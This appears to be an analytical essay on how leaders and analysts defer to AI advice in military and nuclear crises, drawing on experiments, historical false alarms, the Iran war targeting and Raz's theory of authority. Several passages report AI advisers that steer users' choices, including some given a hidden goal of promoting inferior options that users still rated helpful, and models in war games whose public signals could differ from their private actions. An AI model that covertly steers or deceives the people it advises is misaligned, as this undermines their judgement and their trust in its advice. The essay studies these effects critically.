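The trial was limited to a single task with invented data, and the participants understood the statistics but not the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. The agent was also instructed to take sides, unlike an ordinary assistant. But ordinary assistants also favour some options over others. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it picked the same five options in 91%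 of runs.

### Cognitive surrender

In the trial, the agent always had a respectable case, whereas Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, studied what people do when the machine is plainly wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments with 1,372 participants on an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

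Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the experimenters secretly controlled whether its answers were correct. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from cognitive offloading, in which a tool supports a person's judgement without replacing it. For example, a planner who has software add up the tonnage of blockaded ships is offloading, while one who asks it whether the blockade is a bluff and passes on the reply with little scrutiny is surrendering.

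Surrender also raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, as *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out in applying the idea to software teams. People who trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability, or enjoyed hard thinking less tended to surrender more.

The 73% figure probably overstates how irrational people are. Chatbots are now very good at short puzzles, so someone who has used them for a year has decent grounds for believing their answers. The experiment made a normally reliable tool give wrong answers without warning. Much of the reliance it recorded may have been justified, and how much was unreasonable depends on how easily each person could have spotted the mistake. One line of arithmetic is enough to catch a wrong answer to a puzzle about a bat and a ball, but there is no such check for an estimate of Beijing's intentions.

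### Refusing good advice, and hesitating

Radiologists have shown the opposite failure, deferring too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which doctors read scans with the help of an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. On average the tool did not improve their work, and they frequently overrode its confident predictions. The doctors kept control by doing this, but patients would have done better if they had overridden the tool less often.

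In some experiments, the AI belongs to the adversary. The political scientist Christopher Whyte presented security professionals with a simulated attack by an AI system, and they became more hesitant. Because the AI was the attacker's, this is weak evidence that they distrust AI advice. Such hesitation could keep a crisis from escalating, or it could use up the hours in which a leader might have contained it.

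Erik Lin-Greenberg of MIT has come closest to studying national leaders, with survey experiments on US national security practitioners. His summary for the Cato Institute, *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, reports that the use of AI by friendly or rival forces significantly affected the practitioners' decisions in a hypothetical crisis, but doesn't give the size or direction of the effect. The finding is evidence that experienced officials react to the use of AI, but not that they defer to its judgements.

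### What makes people defer more

Expertise protects people in some of these experiments but not in others. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a small study in which 20 professionals talked aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and inspected the agent's work, and finished less as a result. But IT之家 reports that in the Anthropic trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect of the lean.

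The most likely explanation is that expertise helps people catch mistakes but helps much less when there is no mistake to catch. An expert who inspects an agent's code may find a bug, but the code won't show that yield per hectare was one of two good measures. Even when there is a right answer, skill doesn't always prevent errors. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid, though six is a very small group. It also describes estate agents who valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but most of the estate agents, unlike the students, denied it.

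Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Because a consistently accurate system is rarely wrong, its users get out of the habit of looking for errors.

Horowitz and Kahn note that research on algorithm aversion suggests people grow warier of algorithms as a decision becomes more important. Shaw and Nave tested a mild version of higher stakes by offering rewards for correct answers. Rewards improved performance overall, but a faulty AI still lowered accuracy. A faulty AI also lowered accuracy under a time limit, although an accurate AI made up for some of the harm done by haste. The small payments in that study and the West Point cadets' bonus, worth 0.1% of their course marks, are too minor to show much about a decision on war.

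Explanations can make people defer to an AI less or more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation reduces blind acceptance when it makes an error easy to spot. A minister could easily check a map reference that leads straight to the photograph of an empty port, but would need a lawyer to check four pages on shipping law. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the Anthropic trial, the agent won people over through its explanations.

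Many advisers on good practice recommend forming a view before consulting the AI, to avoid *anchoring*. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. On 77% of the choices in the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

Answering first does not reliably protect people, however. The cadets answered first and seldom followed wrong advice, but answering first gave much less protection to the 233 people in an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), participants rated four options in an everyday dilemma, such as which fitness tracker to buy, talked to an AI adviser and then rated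 the options again. Some of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. Preference for the inferior options rose by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of the people these advisers misled called them helpful.

These findings may conflict because the cadets received only a verdict of friend or foe, which they could compare with what they had just seen, while Sabour's participants and the analysts in the Anthropic trial who changed sides received arguments. People are probably more likely to keep to a judgement they have already made when they face a verdict than when they face a conversation, though nobody has tested the two side by side. If so, a president should worry more about a system that can discuss its estimate than about one that only reports a probability.

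### From analysts to heads of government

The participants in these studies resemble a president's staff more than the president. A staff officer who spends a night working with an AI agent, choosing which reports to include and how to measure Chinese intentions, is in almost exactly the position of the 50 analysts. If the officer behaves as they did, the agent's preferences will determine most of those choices, and the officer will not mention this in the memo. The president will then read the memo as the officer's own judgement, and will discount it, if at all, only for the officer's known habits.

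Layers of staff can weaken the effect. Suppose an agent's lean shifts the officer's ranking of escorts and sanctions by 72 points, as in the trial, the officer's ranking shifts the national security adviser's by 50 points, and the adviser's shifts the president's by 50. If the lean reaches the president only through this chain, it moves the final decision by 0.72 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 18 points. This is the best reason to think that a well-staffed leader is safer than a lone analyst. But the calculation assumes that each person judges independently. If the adviser has privately put the same question to the same model, the adviser will take the officer's memo as confirmation and have less reason to resist it.

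Leaders with strong prior views may defer to AI less than most of the laboratory evidence suggests. The analysts who changed sides had held their opinions about a fictional cooperative for only minutes, whereas a president may have argued about China for thirty years. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis documented how readily statesmen fit new information into what they already believe. A leader who does this may ignore a good AI assessment as easily as a good human one. This protects the leader's control over the broad direction of policy. It gives much less protection on technical questions, such as how long Taiwan's gas reserves will last, where the leader has no prior view and might not notice a bias in the AI's analysis. Strong prior views also would not protect a leader from a system that flatters its user by agreeing.

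The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared paired experiments on elites and ordinary citizens in 2022 and found that the two groups usually responded in much the same way. His comparison covered political decisions in general, not advice from machines, so it supports only a cautious presumption that leaders defer to AI as other people do. Unlike the participants, heads of government are surrounded by people with their own reasons to object, which gives them some protection. It is not known whether those people would catch an AI's bias or amplify it. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on teams and on mid- and late-career officers.

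The experiments have other gaps that matter in crises. Participants used AI themselves, so the results don't show how a senior person responds to AI conclusions passed on by someone else, whether or not they are labelled as AI-generated. The experiments also lasted only minutes or about an hour, whereas an adviser might use the same system for two years and either learn its faults or stop looking for them. Armed forces could gather such evidence during their normal work, but Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgement. A former senior military official told the outlet that the pace of deployment might be the reason.

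The most serious gap in the evidence may be errors of omission, where people miss something because a system raised no alarm. The West Point experiment could not measure these errors because every participant received advice and had to respond to it. A president reading a two-page summary more often gets no alarm, and so has no particular reason to ask about a report that the software left out.

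## Time pressure and the speed of rivals

A president who suspects that a summary has left something out can ask for the reports behind it, provided there is time to read them. Many people who work on defence expect AI to take that time away. Their argument goes like this:

1. A rival that adopts AI shortens its decision cycle, which runs from noticing an event to acting on it.
2. The slower side loses something it cannot recover, such as its missiles, a port or the chance to stop a landing.
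3. Checking an AI assessment takes time that the slower side no longer has.
4. Both sides therefore act on assessments that nobody has checked, and each can point to the other's haste to justify its own.

If the argument is sound, a leader with good advisers and full legal powers could lose real authority because another country bought faster software. American commanders already talk about AI as a way to outpace an enemy. In March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command praised AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

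Whether a leader should skip checking an AI assessment depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose one assessment in ten is wrong, acting on a wrong one does 100 units of harm to the country, and a four-hour check catches eight errors in ten. The check then prevents 8 units of harm on average (0.1 × 0.8 × 100). If each hour of delay does 1 unit of harm, the check does 4 and is worth making. If each hour does 3, the check does 12, and the leader does better to act at once. A leader will also skip the check if they believe, even without evidence, that a rival has made delay more harmful. The rival, seeing this, may raise its own estimate of that harm, and both governments could end up rushing without either having measured it.

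### What AI speeds up

AI has made some military analysis much faster. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. The assessment found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it.

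Analysis is only one part of a decision cycle, however. Suppose a commander needs an hour to strike a mobile missile launcher, including 50 minutes to find and identify it. If software makes that part ten times faster, the strike takes 15 minutes. Now suppose a president needs five days to respond to the Taiwan blockade, one for analysis and four for talking to advisers, allies and Congress. The same speedup in analysis cuts the response time only to 4.1 days. A head of government can become much faster only by leaving out the people who might object, which doesn't require AI.

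Leaders also rarely know how fast a rival is. Little is publicly known about how far China has built AI into its high command. The contractors who sell decision software, and the commands that want it, have an incentive to describe rivals as fast.

### Minutes: a reported missile attack

A leader has the least time to decide when warned that nuclear missiles are on their way. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less.

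Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, worked out how the half hour between launch and impact would be spent. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines within about a minute. Warning crews then have about three minutes to judge whether the attack is real. Officers must get the president on a secure line and describe the options, in a briefing that could last as little as 30 seconds. The president's order must reach the launch crews in time for their missiles to leave the silos before the warheads land. Blair estimated that this left the president roughly six minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan, writing about Soviet submarines off the East Coast, complained in his memoir *An American Life* of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

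This deadline is older than AI. It comes from the speed of missiles, which a rival's software cannot increase, and partly from policy. A president has to hurry to launch the land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. A president willing to lose them could wait, because American submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack. But waiting would be very hard for someone who may be dead in fifteen minutes, so in practice the president is still under time pressure.

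Three false alarms give some idea of who can use those minutes.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live computers. Within minutes, crews checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and concluded that the alarm was false. By then fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, writes in *From the Shadows* that an alarm in this period woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. It may have been another false alarm, in June 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip. The caller first reported 220 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when a third call told him that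 the other warning systems had detected nothing.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He could not check the warning against radar, because missiles that far away would still have been below the horizon of Soviet radars. But he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new equipment. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that if he had passed it on, "nobody would have said a word against it".

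On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket climbing off Norway. Its path resembled that of a missile an American submarine might fire to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase and conferred with his military chiefs for several minutes, until the track showed the rocket heading away from Russia. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin ever came close to ordering a strike.

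Of these false alarms, only the Norwegian rocket is known to have reached a head of state while still unresolved. Yeltsin had time to watch the rocket's path, but not to find out that Norway's letter announcing the launch had gone astray. In the other two cases, people well below the leader rejected the alarm. The NORAD crews did so in 1979 because they had separate instruments, and Petrov did so in 1983 because he knew what a real attack should look like.

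The effect of AI on such an alarm therefore depends a lot on what the crew sees. Software could compare satellite and radar data in a second and show any disagreement between them, which would have helped in 1979. But if it merged every sensor into a single figure, such as a 94% chance of attack, it would hide that disagreement, and a crew with three minutes would have little reason to reject the figure. The president would have a few more seconds to decide, but the crew, who are otherwise the people most likely to stop a mistake, would probably let it through.

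### A computer model of surprise attack

Soviet leaders in the 1980s also relied on a computed estimate, but they had much more time to consider it. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ordered officers abroad to watch for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers in London counted the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and watched for blood drives.

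The KGB had a computer model that compared Soviet with American strength using some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political measures. A US presidential advisory board described it in a secret 1990 review, declassified in 2015. The model set American strength at 100, and KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60 or, preferably, 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

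A member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could hardly have told whether a drop from 60 to 45 came from new American missiles, a poor Soviet economy or a change in the weights. The reports from abroad were not much of a check either. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said his colleagues sent alarming signs they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more.

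Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some aircraft on alert. The advisory board concluded that Soviet fear had been genuine and dangerous. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Soviet-bloc archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders had not expected an imminent attack. Nobody has shown that the score determined any decision. It also changed over months, so Soviet leaders had time to question it. If they did trust it too much, the more likely causes were fear of surprise and subordinates who reported what their superiors expected, both of which could also affect a president who has a week to decide.

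### Hours: air defence and cyberattacks

In air defence, leaders mostly give up control in advance. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew that was expecting an American attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. No head of government can take part in a decision made that quickly. Even when an unidentified aircraft is an hour away, the leader mostly applies rules about when to fire. If a rival's AI shortens the warning, leaders may delegate more, but they write those rules in peacetime and can take months to test the software the crews will use.

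Only the defensive part of the response to a cyberattack needs to happen within hours. Software can cut off an infected network within seconds, and staff can reconnect it if the software was wrong. Retaliation can wait, so a leader who orders it to be automatic accepts an unnecessary deadline. In June 2017 the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine and did billions of dollars of damage around the world. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, almost eight months later, and they could still respond then.

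### Days: most crises

Most crises last for days or weeks, but the slower side can still lose something permanently. In late February 2014 Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea's parliament and airports, and Russia annexed the peninsula about three weeks later. By the time Western leaders had agreed on what was happening, they could no longer prevent it. A Chinese landing on Taiwan might work the same way. A blockade is slower because fuel and food take weeks to run short.

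The war with Iran is the clearest recent test of what a slower side loses. The US-Israeli attack began on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor, with Maven's help it hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 in a month, and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Iran could not react nearly that fast, and many of its losses are permanent. Yet in late November it was still attacking American forces and the few tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper had reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

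Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, since the United States and Israel also had far more firepower. But that makes Iran's survival more telling, because the speed argument should have held most easily against a slow and weak country.

### A thousand targets in a day

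The opening of the same war is also the best-documented case of people checking machine-assisted work at high speed. The case concerns military staffs rather than a head of government. A president who orders a campaign on this scale cannot inspect every target, with or without AI.

CSIS puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. Palantir's Shyam Sankar gave a lower figure in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, where he said the campaign carried out more than twice as many strikes a day as earlier conflicts of this size. The first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Early reports, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), cited Iranian state media's figure of 175 or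 more.

Most of what has emerged about the strike on the Iranian school points to old data, though many people immediately blamed AI. Former officers interviewed for Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) said that the compound was probably on a target list the military had built up over decades, and that people would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and its own entrance, but a reviewer would have noticed these changes only by comparing the images with older ones. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that the military's investigation would probably blame outdated information.

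According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times later found that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry. Commanders could also have ordered a check of the intelligence behind each target, but it is unclear whether they did.

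*Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Until the findings are public, nobody outside can rule out that AI contributed. Press accounts citing US officials mention over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence. Published descriptions of Maven's role also differ. Albergotti reports that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas senior officials cited by Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said Maven helped identify top-priority targets.

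The evidence so far does not support the claim that lack of time made checking impossible before the Minab strike. The military had more than six years to act on the analyst's note. The United States and Israel also started the war, so they chose the day, although intelligence about where Iran's leaders would be may have tied them to a particular morning. Targeting errors like this one also happen without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with two in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians.

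AI may still have made the error more likely by raising the number of targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and Feldstein says that operators have very little time to review each one. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control as AI reduces the time for people to intervene. If the military had been able to hit only a hundred targets that day, it would have had to choose them more strictly, and might not have chosen the compound at Minab.

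But reviewers can work in parallel. If two people spent half an hour on each of the thousand targets, the job would take 1,000 hours, which 84 people could finish in one 12-hour shift, and the Pentagon could find 84 people. Software could also do a first pass, for example by comparing every target with public maps and business listings, one of which included the school. If it flagged 5% of the targets, giving those the same review would take 50 hours of work. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

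The checking, then, was probably limited by how many people and tools the military assigned to it. A president can run short of staff in the same way. If AI lets the Pentagon send the White House twenty plans a day instead of two, and the same four officials read them, each plan gets a tenth of the attention even though no rival has done anything.

### Where leaders find more time

AI can also give leaders time by warning them earlier. If software analyzing satellite images detects ships and fuel gathering at Chinese ports a month before a blockade, the president has weeks to consider questions that would otherwise have to wait until the crisis. American intelligence agencies warned of Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine roughly three to four months ahead. The government used that time to persuade allies, prepare sanctions and publish some of what it knew, but it did not prevent the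 war.

Earlier signs are more ambiguous, however, and real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance that a rival is preparing to attack in any given week is one in 10,000. A system detects 95% of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet weeks. It would raise a false alarm about once every two years, and the chance that any given alarm was real would be just under 1%. That is about a hundred times the usual risk, which is a good reason to investigate but far too weak a reason to strike first. Earlier warning therefore helps a leader who uses the extra weeks to investigate, but it could make things worse if the leader treats the alarm as proof.

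In the Taiwan exercise, Chivvis and Kavanagh found that AI might slow leaders down because it produces more material to weigh and authenticate, and its answers raise new questions. Their scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish that it was fake, while Congress and the public demanded a tougher response. The delay could leave the United States lagging behind China, but it could also give officials time to question their assumptions.

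That finding counts against the idea that AI always speeds up a decision. It offers less reassurance that officials will check the system's advice, because Chivvis and Kavanagh also expected short deadlines to increase the pressure to go along with it. One of their experts compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Officials who have spent a morning dealing with a fake video may well have less time to check a more important assessment.

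Leaders can also refuse to be rushed. Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for six days after first seeing the photographs of the missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy believed they would have chosen something much riskier if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The president's advisers had agreed earlier that the air force would destroy a missile site if this happened, and several wanted to go ahead. The president held off, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

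During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had six days to deliberate partly because Moscow did not know he had seen photographs of the missile sites. A president today might not get that time, since a commercial satellite company could sell similar pictures to a newspaper. But Kennedy's later refusal to retaliate for the downing of a U-2 did not depend on secrecy. His own side had set the deadline for retaliating, and he could waive it because he had not handed the decision to anyone else.

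### Giving up control on purpose

A leader may also want to be unable to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain in a bargain by giving up some of their choices. A driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that removes a later choice so that others will believe a threat or promise.

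Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, apply the idea to nuclear threats. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO defends Estonia. The threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite a nuclear attack on Russia. Russia might make it more believable by having a computer carry it out automatically.

Some invented numbers show why this could work. Suppose NATO would gain 1 from rescuing Estonia and lose 100 in a nuclear attack. It should then stay out if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 1%. NATO should therefore intervene if it believes there is a 0.2% chance that a Russian leader would carry out the threat, but stay out if it believes there is a 20% chance that a program would.

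Schwartz and Horowitz put a scenario like this to British members of Parliament and the general public in a survey experiment. When the threat was automated, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. The result is useful because some respondents were politicians, but the crisis was fictional. It is also much weaker evidence about whether a Russian president would agree to build such a system than about how people facing the threat would react. Rulers who have spent their careers preventing anyone else from controlling their weapons may not want to hand control to a program. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, such as the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024, would also rule out the system if kept.

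The nearest historical case is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer, so a person would still make the final decision. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it was of little use as a threat. But it may have given Soviet leaders more time to decide. People familiar with the system told the journalist Nicholas Thompson, for a 2009 article in *Wired*, that a leader who knew retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

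If Russia made an automated threat over Estonia, its leader would exercise real authority once, when choosing what would trigger a launch, and would have none afterwards unless the system could be switched off. A hidden switch would preserve some control, but the threat would lose force if NATO suspected the switch existed. Any safeguard against a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 would also weaken the threat, because NATO would fear a launch less if someone could stop it.

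The program would also have to determine whether NATO had intervened, which can be a matter of interpretation. Allied troops were already stationed in Estonia before the imaginary invasion, and some might fire back in self-defense. A British prime minister deciding whether to send them ammunition would have to guess how the program would classify the delivery, and the Russian president might not know either.

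## When deferring to an AI adviser is legitimate

Losing control of a decision is not always wrong. Few people would blame a patient for accepting a surgeon's choice of operation, though the patient has little control over that choice. President Brandt, who accepted an AI system's ranking of naval escorts above sanctions when nobody could check it, might have a similar defence. Whether the defence works depends on when it is right to act on someone else's judgement instead of one's own.

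The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception* holds that authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. Raz developed it in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* and revised it twenty years later. In *The Problem of Authority*, he described his subject as the possible justification of "subjecting one's will to that of another". He was writing about governments and laws, but Brandt's case raises the same problem.

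### Raz's conditions

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains Raz's theory of authority through a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. Under the *dependence thesis*, the board should base its rules mainly on reasons that already apply to the members, such as their interest in a well-run club. Under the *normal justification thesis*, the core of the theory, the board has authority over a member if she is likely to act better on the reasons that apply to her by following its rules than by weighing those reasons herself. This may be so because the board knows about accidents she has never heard of.

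Under the *pre-emption thesis*, the rule replaces the reasons the board had to weigh. A member who thinks slides are harmless fun should not weigh that against the ban, because the board has already taken it into account. Raz compared this to a court's refusal to rehear a case it has decided.

The *independence condition* limits legitimate authority to matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Members of a club lose little when its board decides about water toys. But a service that chose spouses better than people do themselves would still have no authority over whom they marry.

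Legitimacy must also be knowable, because people can improve their decisions by following an authority only if they can reliably tell whether it is legitimate. In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz says that the more important the matter, the more inquiry this takes. A president who may go to war on a system's advice needs a great deal of evidence about the system, far more than a club member needs about her board.

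Raz applied these conditions separately to each person and subject. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) discusses his example of drug safety, where most people do well to follow the law but a pharmacologist may know better. Similarly, an AI system could have authority over a president about fuel stocks but not about Beijing's intentions.

A machine can meet all the conditions for legitimate deference. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend when two aircraft get too close. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the system told a Russian crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo jet that was descending on its own system's instruction. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now require pilots to follow the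 system even when the controller contradicts it. Both crews want to avoid a collision, and they do so more reliably by obeying. No pilot has a stake in personally choosing the direction, and testing can establish in advance how well the system works. A pilot who weighs the system's instruction against the controller's also defeats its purpose, because the other crew is relying on that pilot to obey.

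### Authority over belief and authority over action

Experts and commanders have different kinds of authority. A weather forecaster gives people a reason to believe it will rain, which philosophers call *theoretical* or *epistemic* authority. A naval commander gives a captain a duty to sail, which they call *practical* authority. Within limits, the captain has a duty to follow the order whatever it is, so an order to stay in port would have been just as binding. Brandt treated the system's ranking like an order, since Brandt would have ordered sanctions if the system had ranked them first.

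The philosopher Stephen Darwall thought that Raz's normal justification test confuses the two kinds. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) analyses Darwall's main example, in which a man saving for retirement would do best by following a financial expert's directives. The expert seems to pass the test, yet she has no right to his obedience.

Raz agreed that the pension expert has no practical authority. In his view, the man she advises should believe that *if* he is to invest in a pension fund, the one she names is the right one. Once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so an order would add nothing. McBride points out that much depends on the "if", because to tell the man to invest at all, the expert would need to know far more, presumably including his debts, his family and what he wants from his old age.

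An AI adviser may have good evidence for a conditional claim, such as "if you want food ships to reach Taiwan within a week, escorts have the best chance". Advising a leader to order the escorts also requires a judgement about how many sailors' lives the food is worth, what the country owes Taiwan and how much risk of nuclear war its people should bear. A system that ranks escorts first is in effect giving that advice, though its evidence may support only the conditional claim.

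Raz thought practical authority fits best where someone has to coordinate people or set a boundary that reason leaves vague. Some of the work in a crisis is of this kind. Software might assign forty ships from five navies to shipping lanes and sailing times, and each captain should then keep to the assigned slot even if another looks just as good. But the captains owe this obedience to the commanders who adopted the schedule, and the commanders owe obedience to the president. Nobody has the same kind of authority over the president. An AI system could therefore have at most an expert's authority over a president, and only if it knows better and the president can tell that it does.

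### Does following the system do better?

The normal justification thesis compares the adviser with the leader's own judgement, which is often poor. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that 284 experts, whose forecasts he had collected over about twenty years, did little better on average than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, is sceptical of AI in decisions on war but calls the human record "dismal". Leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory, and in February 2022 many Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

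AI systems forecast ordinary world events well. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and models estimate the probability of future events, so no model can have read the answers. Forecasts are graded with a version of the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around November 2026. Models have improved a great deal since that report, so a president's system may forecast everyday events about as well as the best people and better than most officials.

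A better track record is a good reason to believe the system about next month's oil price or the number of clashes on a border. It is a weaker reason to follow the system's advice in a confrontation, partly because comparing its judgment with a leader's requires so many cases. If a leader picks the better response in 70% of crises and the system in 80%, reliably detecting the difference would take roughly 300 crises with both answers on record, and nuclear powers have had far fewer confrontations than that.

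Advice also depends on forecasts that nobody can score. Suppose the system estimates a 20% chance that China opens fire if the president sends escorts and a 5% chance if the president imposes sanctions. The president can take only one course at first, so the estimate for the other remains untested. A system could have an excellent record of forecasting events that its user's choices don't affect and still be poor at comparing its user's options.

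### What the crisis simulations add

Simulations can supply the missing cases, though they differ from real crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither saw the other's choice first. The actions ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear launch. Occasionally, an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

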